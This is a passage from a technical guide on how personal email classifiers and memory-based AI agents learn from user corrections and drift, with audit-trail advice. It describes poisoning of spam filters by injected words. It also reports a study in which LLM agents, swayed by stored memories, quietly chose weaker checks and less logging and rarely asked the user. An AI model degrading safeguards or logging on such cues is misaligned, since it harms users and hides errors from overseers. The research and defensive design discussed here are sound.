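The update also affects other mail. If another message had a probability of 0.20 but shared only the sender with the first, the manual correction would raise its probability to 0.24. So one correction has a small effect on many messages, whereas a sender rule has a full effect on all mail from one address. This makes a mistaken correction less harmful than a mistaken rule. But users may think the system has ignored them, because it often handles the next similar message the same way as before.

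Lu and colleagues argued that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Large updates make the classifier unstable and small ones make it slow to respond, so EPIC looked for a matching earlier message before relying on its weights.

Weights are harder to inspect than rules. A developer can list them, but no single weight corresponds to "archive promotions from this sender". They are also harder to reverse. If Maya changes her mind and marks the same message as unimportant, again with *C* = 10, its probability falls from 0.33 only to 0.28, not to the original 0.20. Subtracting the first change works only if no other update has followed, because each update depends on the probabilities produced by earlier ones. A clean reversal means restoring an older copy of the weights and repeating every later update except the unwanted one. This requires the correction records and the saved features.

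Judged against users' own actions on ordinary mail, Priority Inbox was about 80% accurate. It missed important messages three to four times as often as it wrongly promoted unimportant ones, although people had opened some of the "missed" messages without considering them important. Aberdeen and colleagues also compared Google employees who received similar amounts of mail. About 2,000 who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than those who didn't, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. The groups may have differed in other ways, so Priority Inbox may not account for the whole difference.

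### Past rejections as examples

PaperRouter-Agent, which files research papers, saves a case each time the user rejects a suggested folder or files the paper elsewhere. When it later considers the same folder for another paper, it looks for rejections involving similar papers and adds them to the language model's prompt. Zhou and colleagues intend this to make the model more cautious about the folder without ruling it out.

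For email, the system might retrieve Maya's three archived promotions when a fourth arrives and show the model what she did with them. A payment notice from the same address might retrieve them too, since the layout and the sender's name are the same. The model could still identify the message as being about a failed payment, which rule 14 couldn't do. But the examples would have no effect if the search failed to find them.

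Stored examples are easy to read and delete. The decision record should list the ones that went into the prompt, just as it should for entries from a preference memory.

There is no evidence yet of how well this works. In the user study, each person saw the same 20 papers in both rounds, and Zhou and colleagues left a longer study of the feedback memory to future work. Their pseudocode sends earlier rejections to the step that checks each folder, but the published prompt for that step has no place to include them.

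PaperRouter-Agent matches conference and year folders directly against the paper's details, without calling the model. Rejections are added only to the model's prompt, so rejecting one of these folders would apparently change nothing. An email classifier that applies fixed rules before calling a model would have the same problem. Maya could correct rule 14 repeatedly without changing how it sorts her email, because her corrections would go only to the model.

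### Notes written by a language model

Some mail assistants store what they learn as text. *Agents From Scratch*, an open-source guide from the software company LangChain, builds an email assistant in stages. The first version sorts mail and writes replies. Later versions add human approval and then a lasting memory that learns from feedback.

Another open-source project, *ai email assistant*, stores corrections in such a memory, according to its documentation. The assistant sorts each message into "respond", "notify" or "ignore". When it labels a message "notify", it stops and waits for the user. If the user chooses to reply, the assistant updates a text called "triage_preferences" to record that the user wants to respond to this type of message.

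The documentation leaves the meaning of "this type" to the assistant. If Maya replied to a notice about a failed payment, the assistant might write "respond to payment problems", "respond to the billing platform" or "respond to messages about client invoices". Each note would cover a different set of emails, and the choice depends on how the model happens to describe one email.

In the course lesson *email assistant with semantic + episodic + procedural memory*, a language model revises the assistant's instructions after the user gives feedback. The assistant has four sets of instructions, including those for mail to ignore, mail to mention and mail to answer. The user doesn't give separate feedback on each set, so the model also has to work out which ones to change. A complaint about the tone of a draft could in principle change how the assistant sorts mail.

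Other products learn from corrections through a simpler process. Agno's *Gmail Inbox Triage*, an example for developers, sets the agent's user memory to "always" and instructs the agent to remember any corrections to its drafts.

A written note can express conditions that would be awkward to write as a rule, such as "archive marketing from suppliers unless it mentions a price increase for a service I use". A note is easy to read, but reading it doesn't show which messages the model will apply it to. Finding out requires running the model on stored messages with and without the note. Later rewrites can distort a note, so the system should save each version together with the corrections that led to it.

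### Propose a preference before using it

Whatever form the preference takes, the classifier can treat it as a proposal until there is reason to trust it. Rule 14 would probably have failed at the second of these steps:

1. **Propose.** The classifier writes down the preference, its scope and the corrections behind it, and marks it "proposed". It starts with the narrowest scope that would also cover new messages, which here is promotions from the billing platform.
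2. **Preview.** It applies the preference to the past 90 days of mail and lists the messages it would have handled differently, with those Maya opened or answered at the top. For rule 14, that list would have started with 13 payment notices.
3. **Confirm.** It asks Maya whether to archive promotions from this sender, and offers "just these three" and "everything from this sender" as alternatives. Each option shows the number of messages it would have affected.
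4. **Try it without acting.** For a while, the classifier leaves matching messages in the inbox but adds "would have archived" to their decision records. It then compares these entries with what Maya did.
5. **Activate.** The preference takes effect under a new preference-set number. Maya can undo it at any time, and the program shows her the first few messages it archives.

The preview borrows from EluciDebug, which showed how many messages contained a word while the user was still typing it. Kulesza and colleagues also gave users unlimited undo, so they could experiment without fear of making the classifier permanently worse.

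The trial is useful even after Maya confirms the preference, because people approve things without thinking them through. If she had confirmed the broad rule, a two-week trial would probably have flagged about two payment notices. They would have stayed in her inbox, and her opening them would have given the classifier evidence against the rule before it hid anything.

However, a trial can't prove that a rule is safe. Five matching messages without a disagreement are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%. At three promotions every two weeks, ten matches would take almost seven weeks. It makes sense to end the trial after a set number of matches, perhaps five, and to rely on the preview for evidence about rarer kinds of mail.

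This procedure would be excessive for a preference that only adds a coloured tag. The classifier can apply such a preference immediately and offer an undo button. The full procedure is justified for preferences that hide or delete mail. If Maya ignores a proposal, the classifier should leave it inactive, and she will have to archive a few more promotions by hand.

### When two preferences disagree

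When a message matched several earlier corrections, EPIC applied the latest one. This rule is simple and lets people change their minds, but it can go wrong when the corrections have different scopes. Suppose Maya marks a promotion as low priority because of its sender, then marks a notice from the same sender as high priority because its subject contains "payment failed". The next failed-payment notice is high priority, as she wants. But if she then marks another promotion as low priority because it came from that sender, that becomes her latest correction, and the next failed-payment notice is low priority.

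When preferences conflict, comparing their scope before their dates is safer. If one preference covers only part of the mail that another covers, the narrower one should apply, because it is usually an exception to the broader one. "Keep payment notices from this sender" would then override "archive everything from this sender", whichever came first. If two preferences overlap but neither contains the other, such as one for a sender and one for a subject phrase, the classifier should take the action that keeps the message visible and record the conflict. It should use recency only to choose between preferences with the same scope.

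Preferences that Maya wrote or confirmed should also override ones the classifier inferred. If she has confirmed a rule to archive everything from the platform and later moves two payment notices back to her inbox, the classifier should propose an exception and show her the two notices, rather than silently add it. The decision record should list every preference that matched, including any that were overridden. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a preference that had no effect was overridden or didn't match.

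### Expiry dates

Some preferences are meant to be temporary. Maya may want every message about a trade fair at the top of her inbox until the fair is over, and a preference like that can have an end date from the start.

Inferred preferences should have a review date too, say six months after activation. The classifier then shows Maya what the preference has done, for example "archived 38 promotions from your billing platform", and prompts her to keep or remove it. If she doesn't respond, an inferred preference that hides mail should lapse, so that its messages appear in the inbox again. She may not have objected only because she hasn't looked at the archived messages.

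The classifier can ask Maya about an old rule that she wrote herself, but it should keep following the rule until she answers. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of thermostats that learn from their users, in which people stopped giving feedback when the system seemed to disregard it. If Maya's rule stopped working without notice, it would look like the same fault. The audit trail should record any expiry as a change to the preference set, because otherwise a developer may later mistake the return of the promotions for a model failure.

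## How rules and trained filters drift

After Maya finds the missed notice, she replaces rule 14 with one that archives mail from the billing platform unless the subject contains the word "payment". All 13 payment notices from the past 90 days contained that word, so the preview shows no problem, and the rule works well for five months. Then the platform rewrites its templates, and the rule archives a message with the subject "Final notice: card declined for invoice 2291" because it doesn't contain "payment".

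The classifier has drifted even though it hasn't changed, because its decisions no longer match what Maya wants. Drift can also start in the classifier, when it learns from incomplete or mistaken feedback, or from its own decisions. Each cause needs a different repair, so a developer has to be able to tell them apart in the audit trail.

Most measurements of these effects come from spam filters that researchers tested between 2006 and 2012. Those filters counted words or short strings of characters, and their error rates are now outdated. The causes are less dated, because a newer classifier that learns from its user can receive the same poor feedback.

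### The mail or the user changes

Maya's new rule depended on the platform's wording, which the platform can change at any time. The right label for a newsletter can also change when users' preferences do, even if the newsletter stays the same. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) note in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* that people who tire of a newsletter often start reporting it as spam instead of unsubscribing.

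Trained filters also go out of date. *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction* (Mojdeh, 2012) studies filters trained on mail from an earlier period or from other people. A common measure of error is how often a filter rates a random spam message as less likely to be spam than a random wanted message. For a good filter, this is typically 0.1% or less. In a 2006 competition, filters had to sort people's inboxes without training on those people's labelled mail. Standard methods made this error on about 15% of pairs, and the best entry on about 5%.

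That change was extreme because the training mail came from public collections. Time alone also makes filters worse. Mojdeh cites an experiment in which filters did worse when their training mail was months older than the mail they had to sort.

The best competition entries had also learned from the unlabelled messages in each inbox. When Mojdeh tried this on more realistic mail, it generally gave worse results than training on the labelled messages alone. A classifier therefore can't be relied on to keep up with new mail unless somebody labels some of it.

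A stale rule is easy to recognise if the decision records include the model's label as well as the action. For five months, Maya's rule archived only emails that the model had labelled "promotions". The record for the final notice shows the same rule and version, but the label is "payments". If the user's preferences have changed instead, a sender's emails keep the same labels and subject lines, but the user's corrections reverse from some date on.

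### People don't correct what they don't see

Suppose the classifier archives 400 messages in a week and 20 of them are mistakes, an error rate of 5%. Maya opens 2% of the archived messages, or eight, so on average she sees 0.4 mistakes. If the classifier counts every message she didn't correct as a success, it calculates an error rate of 0.4/400, or 0.1%. Waiting longer doesn't help, because ten weeks would give an average of 4 corrections for 4,000 messages, which is still 0.1%.

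In *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), Sculley studied classifiers that receive feedback on only one of their two possible answers. One of his examples is a spam filter whose users never check the messages marked as spam. He found that one-sided feedback can severely impair simple learners such as the perceptron, which adjusts its weights only after a mistake.

For example, suppose Maya's inbox contains 40 messages of noise that week, and she archives 30 of them by hand. She has then made 30 corrections in favour of archiving and, on average, 0.4 against it, a ratio of 75 to 1, although the classifier wrongly left 40 messages in the inbox and wrongly archived 20. If it gives every correction equal weight, it will archive more mail the following week, including more that she needs, and she will see hardly any of those new mistakes either.

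Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll in which 52% of respondents regularly checked their spam folder for wanted mail, 26% did so occasionally and 12% never did. The respondents were more than 1,000 visitors to a computer security website, who are probably more careful than most people. Mojdeh considers it "out of the question" to ask users to search their junk folders. She adds that they tend to delete spam from the inbox without reporting it, so feedback is often missing for spam that gets through as well as for wanted mail that gets filtered.

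One remedy is to put a few messages in the inbox that the classifier would otherwise have archived, and record what the user does with them. An older method called "apple tasting" adapts ordinary learners to one-sided feedback, but Sculley found that it can request more labels than it needs. Learners that choose which messages to have labeled often did better, as did margin-based learners, which adjust their weights after narrowly correct predictions as well as mistakes. If Maya opens a message that narrowly escaped the archive, a margin-based learner becomes more likely to keep similar mail, so it gets some evidence against archiving even if she never opens the archive.

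A random audit of archived mail supplies the missing feedback directly. It is also possible to correct for unseen messages mathematically. Bendersky, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning with Sparse and Biased Feedback for Personal Search*, describe how Google did this for email search, where people are less likely to look at results further down the list. Their model is

P(click) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(the result is relevant)

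If people look at the fifth result only a fifth as often as the first, each click on it counts five times as much. Showing results in random order can help estimate how often people look at each position, but it can reduce a live search service's quality by up to 30%. The researchers therefore developed a way to estimate this from ordinary clicks instead. Correcting the training data improved their measure of ranking quality by about 2%.

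Applying the same correction to Maya's archive would mean counting each mistake she finds 50 times, because she opens one message in 50. The estimate would be right on average (0.4 × 50 = 20), but in about two weeks out of three she would find no mistakes and it would be zero, while a single mistake would raise it to 50. The method works better for a service with many users than for one inbox. It also assumes that Maya opens archived messages at random. If she opens them to look for something she has missed, a factor of 50 is too high.

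One-sided feedback can look like success in the audit trail, because the classifier archives a larger share of mail while the override rate for archived mail falls. A developer can detect the problem only if the log distinguishes messages the user saw and left alone from those she never saw, as Priority Inbox did.

### The classifier trains on its own verdicts

Some classifiers use their own decisions as training examples. SpamAssassin trains its word filter this way, but with several safeguards. One is a separate training score, which keeps the word filter from pushing a message over a threshold by itself. By default, SpamAssassin learns a message as spam only if this score is at least 12.0, and as wanted mail only if it is below 0.1.

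According to SpamAssassin's documentation, a message must also get at least 3 points from header tests and 3 from body tests to become a training example of spam. A message with 11 header points and 2 body points would therefore not qualify, although its total is 13. An administrator can lift this requirement for tests that are extremely reliable signs of spam.

SpamAssassin's source code for this step, *AutoLearnThreshold.pm*, also skips learning from a message if the final verdict contradicts the proposed training label, or if the word filter's own score favors the opposite label by more than one point. It can log the reason for skipping each message, such as too few body points, as debugging output. An administrator who saves this output can use it to explain the "autolearn=no" entries in the header.

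These safeguards have gaps. If the word filter gives some kind of mail a strong but wrong score, automatic learning won't correct it, because SpamAssassin skips messages on which the filter and the other tests disagree. The conditions for learning a message as wanted mail are also weaker than those for learning it as spam. A new kind of spam that triggers none of the tests gets a score of 0, so SpamAssassin will learn it as wanted mail unless the word filter already scores it as likely spam.

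SpamAssassin has a setting that stops its word filter from training on messages it already classifies correctly with near certainty. The documentation says this usually works very well and prevents "unnecessary overlearning", but the setting is off by default to preserve the program's older behaviour.

Training on a program's verdicts doesn't always make a filter worse. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained personal filters entirely on the verdicts of an existing filter, the teacher. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when set to block the same share of wanted mail as the teacher. The last column is for a filter that learned from correct labels on about 1% of the messages.

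| Teacher | Missed by the teacher | Naive Bayes, taught by it | Logistic regression, taught by it | Logistic regression, taught with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial desktop filter | 6.64% | 0.29% | 5.98% | 0.04% |
| Webmail service's filter | 0.81% | 0.14% | 1.03% | 0.04% |
| SpamAssassin | 16.70% | 18.86% | 31.36% | 0.65% |

The naive Bayes filter missed far less spam than the desktop filter that taught it, but when SpamAssassin was the teacher, it missed more than SpamAssassin did. Cormack and Mojdeh argue that a personal filter can improve on its teacher only if it can find no pattern in the teacher's errors. The desktop filter recognised spam by comparing it with messages that other people had reported. Whether anyone had reported a message had little to do with its words, so a word-based filter could not learn to repeat the errors. SpamAssassin relies partly on patterns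 in the text, and the personal filters did learn to repeat its mistakes.

The researchers had switched off SpamAssassin's own word filter, so this wasn't a test of its automatic learning. Adding SpamAssassin's score to the naive Bayes filter's score reduced missed spam to 9.13%, but correct labels helped far more. In the tests with the webmail service and SpamAssassin, these labels came from the mailbox's real owner, who occasionally looked through a folder of uncertain messages, which received only 3,843 of 266,424 messages.

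Rule 14's decisions would have been bad training data because its mistakes were so consistent. The rule archived everything from one address, so a model trained on its decisions would soon have learned to do the same. If Maya had then deleted the rule, the model would still have archived her payment notices. The decision records would have shown the same action, with the trained model as its source instead of a user rule.

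A language model may show a similar effect if its prompt includes its earlier decisions, since a claim about an earlier answer was one of the hints that misled models in Young's experiments.

Every training example needs a record of who or what supplied its label. A developer can then exclude labels that came from a rule or an earlier version of the model, either from the start or by retraining if a fault appears later. The records also show what share of recent training examples no person has checked.

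### Corrections can be wrong

Feedback from people has its own errors. Sculley and Cormack (2009), in *Going Mini*, give human error rates of 4%, 5% and 16% for three collections of mail used to test spam filters. Their earlier paper, *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008), reports that such errors can harm or even "break" leading filters that perform almost perfectly with accurate labels. The remedies they tried worked against randomly inserted errors, but much less well against real human errors.

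Cormack and Kołcz reached a more hopeful conclusion a year later. They trained 17 filters on 80,476 messages labeled by volunteers on the SpamOrHam website, and estimated that about 5% of the labels were wrong. Some of the filters were versions they had altered to tolerate wrong labels.

| Filter | Error rate, standard version | Change | Error rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.4% | Stronger regularisation | 0.85% |
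| Logistic regression | 3.6% | Learning rate cut to a tenth | 1.3% |
| Bogofilter | 2.0% | Eight copies, each trained on an eighth of the mail | 1.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 3.6% | Eight copies, each trained on an eighth of the mail | 3.9% |

A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two kinds of examples, and regularisation limits how far that boundary bends to fit individual examples. The standard version made about as many errors as the volunteers, which suggests that it had learned many of their mistakes. With stronger regularisation, it was several times more accurate than the labels it learned from. This is possible because scattered mistakes shift the boundary in different directions and largely cancel out.

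Cormack and Kołcz concluded that people's real errors do about as much damage as random ones. They think the 2008 study got worse results largely because the labels it used for testing were partly wrong. They calculated their own study's error rates against labels they had produced by combining the filters' answers, so they would not have counted a mistake that most of the filters shared. They acknowledge this risk of "group think".

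Mistakes don't always cancel out, because people get some kinds of mail wrong more often than others, as Kołcz and Cormack found in separate work on spam labels. Mojdeh describes an extreme case from a live filter competition in 2008. The organisers judged 500 CNN virus messages to be wanted mail and sent this wrong feedback to the competing filters. The organisers later corrected the final scores. If Maya repeatedly mistakes one client's automatic receipts for advertising, the classifier will learn the same mistake.

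Using fewer features also limits the damage, because a small model has less capacity to memorise individual mistakes. The "mini-filters" in *Going Mini* used between 2 and 64 features instead of about a million, and the best of them performed almost as well as full-sized filters. The mini-filters were most competitive when the training labels came from ordinary people and contained errors.

All these remedies make the classifier respond less to any single correction, so it also responds more slowly when the user really has changed her mind.

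An isolated mistake often shows up in the log as a correction that the user soon reverses or that conflicts with her other decisions about similar mail. The classifier's confidence can help find more of these mistakes. Kołcz and Cormack report that confidence-based methods tend to pick out messages that people are likely to label wrongly. The program could therefore ask the user again about a correction that contradicts a high-confidence label, but it shouldn't discard the correction automatically, because she may be right.

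### Mail on which people disagree

Some corrections are inconsistent because users want different mail, not because anyone made a mistake. Yih and colleagues use the term *gray mail* for messages, such as newsletters and legitimate advertising, that one person could reasonably call spam and another could want. They cite a survey in which two thirds of email users wanted commercial mail from companies they had already bought from, while the other third considered it spam.

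Yih and colleagues compared ways of detecting gray mail on 418 messages that they had examined by hand. The most reliable method over most of the range was to train a detector on mass mailings that had gone to more than ten people in the data and that between 20% and 80% of those people had called spam. Looking for messages the spam filter was unsure about worked worse than most of the alternatives. An uncertain score may only mean that the message is well-disguised spam.

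When the researchers used that detector to send gray mail to a separate spam filter, the combination missed roughly 2% to 6% less spam than a single filter, at low rates of wrongly blocked mail. The separate filter still classified a given message the same way for every user. Chang and colleagues added a simple model of each user's preferences and caught up to 40% more of the spam within gray mail. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all spam and the second only spam in gray mail, but they suggest that personal preferences matter most for disputed mail.

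Gray mail causes trouble for a personal classifier when several people share a mailbox. Suppose Maya's business partner also reads the studio's mail and wants the platform's promotions. Maya archives them, her partner moves them back, and the classifier either keeps switching between the two labels or settles on the one preferred by whoever corrects it more often. Anyone reading the log can see the corrections alternate, and can tell why from the field that records who made each one. The remedy is to keep a separate preference for each person or have them agree on one, since more training can't satisfy both.

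If Maya made all the corrections, the fact that they alternate more likely means that the classifier is missing a feature that matters to her. For example, she might read promotions from the platform only in the month her subscription is due for renewal. Averaging her corrections would give a preference that is wrong either for that month or for the rest of the year.

### Senders influence the training

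Anyone who can send Maya an email can add to the data her classifier learns from. In *Bayesian poisoning*, a spammer exploits this by adding extra words to a message, either to make it look like wanted mail or to damage the spam filter.

Correct spam reports can make a trained filter more likely to misclassify wanted mail. Suppose "invoice" has appeared in 40 of Maya's 1,000 wanted messages and 2 of her 1,000 spam messages, so it is 20 times as common in wanted mail. She then reports 60 new spam messages containing the word. It has now appeared in 62 of 1,060 spam messages, which makes it about 1.5 times as common in spam, and real invoices become more likely to end up in the spam folder.

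When Graham-Cumming tried adding random words to spam in 2004, only 0.04% of the altered messages got past POPFile. A sender who could find out which messages had arrived did better, but needed 10,000 attempts on one user to find a small set of useful words. In other experiments from 2004 and 2005, random or common words had mixed results, but words typical of wanted mail could get spam past a naive Bayes filter. Regular retraining was an effective defence, even when some of the new training mail was poisoned. Blocking remote images also helps, because senders can use them to learn that someone has opened a message.

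Ordinary marketing can have a similar effect. Suppose the billing platform starts putting "payment" in the subject lines of its promotions because more customers open them that way. Under Maya's new rule, these promotions stay in her inbox, and she archives them by hand. A classifier that learns from words would start to treat "payment" as a sign of noise.

To trace either case, a developer has to know which training messages changed a word's weight and who sent them. If a word that was harmless for years becomes a sign of spam within a week, mostly because of messages from one sender or from unfamiliar addresses, the developer can remove those messages and retrain the filter. Limiting how much any one sender's mail can change the weights would reduce the damage in the meantime.

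### Telling drift from wanted change

Some changes in a classifier are desirable, because the purpose of learning is to adapt to the user. In Cormack and Mojdeh's tests, the filters that learned from correct labels missed the least spam. Freezing the classifier wouldn't prevent drift either. Maya's rule about "payment" caused problems because it never changed.

The amount of change is therefore a poor test. A better one is how well the current version and an old one each match what the user wants now. Suppose that six months ago, the classifier agreed with Maya on 92% of a random sample of her mail. She now labels a new sample without seeing the classifier's decisions, and the developer runs both the current version and the one from six months ago on it.

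| Old version, new sample | Current version, new sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | No drift |
| 80% | 92% | The mail or Maya changed, and the classifier kept up |
| 92% | 80% | The classifier learned something wrong |
| 80% | 80% | The mail or Maya changed, and the classifier didn't keep up |

Random samples have to be large to measure such differences accurately. Cormack and Kołcz describe a way to compare two filters that takes less work, by looking only at the messages the filters treat differently. If the two versions disagree on 20 of last month's messages, the program can show Maya those 20 and ask what should have happened to each. If the versions were equally good, Maya's answers would favor the old one on 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the classifier has got worse. Her answers don't have to be perfect,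 as long as they are right more often than chance.

The developer should also weight each message by the harm that misclassifying it would do, as Lucca did for Foyer. Otherwise, a new version could score higher by correctly sorting 15 more newsletters while losing five payment notices, and Maya would be worse off.

The origin of a change also helps show whether anyone wanted it. If Maya wrote or confirmed a preference, she probably wanted the resulting change, at least at the time. Nobody asked for changes that came from messages she never opened or from the classifier's own verdicts, so a developer with little time should examine those first.

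Comparing versions can't reveal a mistake that both make. The old and current versions of Maya's classifier contain the same rule about "payment", so both archive the final notice, and it never appears among the messages they classify differently. Finding it requires checking the archived mail.

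## How an AI agent's written preferences drift

Maya's rule hid the final notice because it depended on one exact word. Suppose she switches to an AI agent that stores its learned preferences as sentences in a preference memory. Her rule becomes the note "Archive marketing from the billing platform, but keep anything about a payment." A language model would probably recognise that "card declined for invoice 2291" is about a payment, so the platform's new wording would do no harm.

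A keyword rule matches the same messages until somebody edits it, but the effect of a note can vary. A language model writes the note and may later rewrite it to save space. When a message arrives, a search has to retrieve the note, and the model has to decide whether it applies. Any of these steps can change what happens to Maya's mail without a new correction from her, and the last two can do so even when the note's text stays the same.

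### A mild preference becomes absolute

Agents rewrite their notes to merge duplicates and keep them short enough to fit in a prompt. The table shows an invented example of how this could go wrong for Maya.

| Version | Note | What the rewrite removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Maya usually archives marketing from her billing platform, but reads its offers in the month before her renewal." | Nothing (the agent wrote this from her corrections) |
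| 2 | "Maya archives marketing from her billing platform." | "Usually" and the exception |
| 3 | "Maya isn't interested in mail from her billing platform." | The limit to marketing |
| 4 | "Never show Maya mail from her billing platform." | Any room for judgement |

Version 4 would hide her failed-payment notices, just as rule 14 did. Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, so someone who compared only neighbouring versions might approve all three rewrites.

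*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. The example is an illustration, and the paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often rewriting has this effect or how many rewrites it takes.

The paper does propose a way to measure the change, using embeddings:

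drift = 1 − similarity(current memory, original record)

This could miss the changes that matter most. Deleting "but keep anything about a payment" from Maya's note removes only a few words, so the two versions may have similar embeddings even though they lead to opposite actions. In a memory with 200 notes, one bad rewrite would barely affect the total.

Lam and colleagues also argue that an agent can limit drift by regularly correcting its notes against the original record. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then *T* rewrites add at most *T* × ε. With a correction after every *N* rewrites, the limit is about *N* × ε, plus any error the correction misses. For ε = 0.01, 100 rewrites could add an error of up to 1.0 without corrections, but only about 0.1 with a correction after every ten. This argument depends on each error being small and the corrections working, and Lam and colleagues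 test neither assumption. In Maya's case, most of the error came from the single rewrite that produced version 3.

Still, it makes sense to keep the original observations in a log that the agent can't edit, and to write each new version of a note from that log instead of from the previous version. Maya's correction records can serve as this log. They show that she archived promotions but not payment notices, which would have been a reason to keep the note limited to marketing emails.

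The paper also proposes a check that rejects any new note that contradicts a protected fact. If "Maya needs to see failed payments" were protected, the check should reject version 4, but it might accept version 3, because "isn't interested in" doesn't strictly contradict that fact. A strict check takes time and can block genuine changes, such as a new address.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, suggests a more direct requirement, that processing a stored item should never widen its scope. An email agent could follow this by asking Maya before accepting any rewrite that would archive more mail than the old version.

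### One incident looks like a habit

A note can also be misleading from the start. Suppose Maya archives two meeting requests from a client during a trade fair because her business partner is handling them. The agent writes, "Maya archives this client's meeting requests." The note looks the same as one based on 50 corrections over a year, and nothing in it limits it to the week of the fair.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of agent memories. Most store a claim about the user without recording its evidence, the situations it covers or whether it still holds. For example, they may record a gift for a friend in the same form as a weekly purchase. The HabitusMem system stores each claim with three extra fields.

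| Field | Entry for Maya | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Archives this client's meeting requests | |
| Evidence | Two corrections, decisions 9310 and 9322 | Treating two cases as a settled habit |
| Scope | The week of the trade fair | Hiding next month's requests |
| Status | Active, superseded or retracted | Following a preference she has changed or withdrawn |

The agent can fill in the scope only if it has some evidence. If Maya never mentioned the fair, the agent should record the scope as "unknown" and ask her before archiving anything else from the client.

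HabitusMem also avoids repeated rewriting. For each new request, a trained model rereads the original history and writes a new set of records, including only those relevant to the request. This is slow. Writing records for 5,000 requests took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 17 seconds each. At that speed, 500 emails a week would take about 2.4 hours.

A Qwen model answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences could change. It got 53.7% right with HabitusMem, 48.9% with the next best memory system, and 56.9% with the full history. Some questions involved email, but they tested how well a model answers a request, not how well it files messages.

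The extra fields accounted for little of this gain, since a version trained to write plain bullet points scored 52.4%, only 1.3 points lower. On shopping and travel tasks, the Qwen model completed 17% of tasks in all four attempts with the plain version, compared with 13% with the extra fields. Matching the records to the request mattered much more, since accuracy fell to 40% when the trained model didn't receive the request.

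The best reason for an email classifier to record a note's evidence, scope and status is that they help people check the note. This requires reliable evidence, but in HabitusMem a language model writes the evidence, and its training examples were checked for format, not for whether their content was true. In an audit trail, ordinary code should therefore fill in the decision numbers.

### Preferences leak into unrelated decisions

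Even an accurate and current preference can affect an unrelated decision. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, using agents that operate software and choose its settings. In one scenario, the agent merges a large product catalogue and must decide how thoroughly to check the data. Its memory includes the fact that the user skims novels. That is no reason to choose the "quick" check over the "comprehensive" one, but agents often made choices of this kind.

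The researchers' benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits and seven fields of work. The traits are impatience, frugality, minimalism, comfort with risk and self-reliance. The fields are healthcare, finance, law, software infrastructure, education, e-commerce and marketing. Eight models ran each scenario five times under each of three conditions:

- no memories beyond the user's name and background
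- five or six neutral memories from the user's private life
- five or six memories from the user's private life that showed the trait

The researchers then calculated a degradation rate, the share of important settings that were worse than in the run without memories. In one run of the catalogue scenario, the data check went from "comprehensive" to "quick" and the duplicate search from "deep" to "fuzzy", while the backup stayed on. Two of the three settings got worse, so the rate was 0.67.

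| Model | Neutral memories | Memories showing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the scenarios to provoke it. A language model wrote each scenario, tested it on GPT-5.2 and revised it up to three times to strengthen the effect. The researchers kept the version with the strongest effect. On a scale from 1 (no effect) to 5 (severe), the first drafts averaged 1.86, and one revision raised the average to 3.37. None of the scenarios involved filing email.

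Some, but not all, of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the settings, such as "quick". To measure how much, Dabas and colleagues gave two models memories that were written for a different scenario about the same trait and shared no such words with the settings. The increase over neutral memories shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

In the scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 0.07 to 0.88 when only a quarter of its memories showed the trait. The models also seldom checked with the user. When they could reply with a question, six of the seven models tested did so in at most 11% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 32%.

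The researchers looked for a cause inside Llama 3.3. The memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave, for example, impatiently or frugally. When the researchers counteracted this shift, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This suggests that the model treated a fact about the user's private life much like an instruction.

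#### Memory products and real tools

In most of the tests, the researchers put the memories directly into the prompt. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three widely used memory frameworks, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem. In these tests, a language model played the user in a short chat, and the framework determined what to store and when to retrieve it. The degradation rate was between 0.35 and 0.41 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.70 and 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are somewhat lower than when the memories were put directly into the prompt, but still far above the neutral rates.

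The frameworks often removed the personal context when they stored a preference. A remark about eating quickly could become a general preference for speed, leaving the model with no record that it came from a conversation about meals.

Settings that a trait could affect are also fairly common in real software. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 publicly listed tools. The researchers then tried to provoke the failure and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

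#### Less logging for a user who likes simplicity

In the scenarios about minimalism, the memories described things like a sparsely furnished home or a dislike of clutter, and the harmful changes included reduced logging and missing metadata. An email agent with the note "Maya likes to keep things simple" might similarly shorten its decision records, which would make its other mistakes harder to find. The model therefore shouldn't be able to change what the system logs. Ordinary code should write the records, with the same fields for every message.

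The same note might lead the agent to archive more of her mail. That is a guess based on the other tasks, but a developer can check it by rerunning the agent without the note.

#### Two defences

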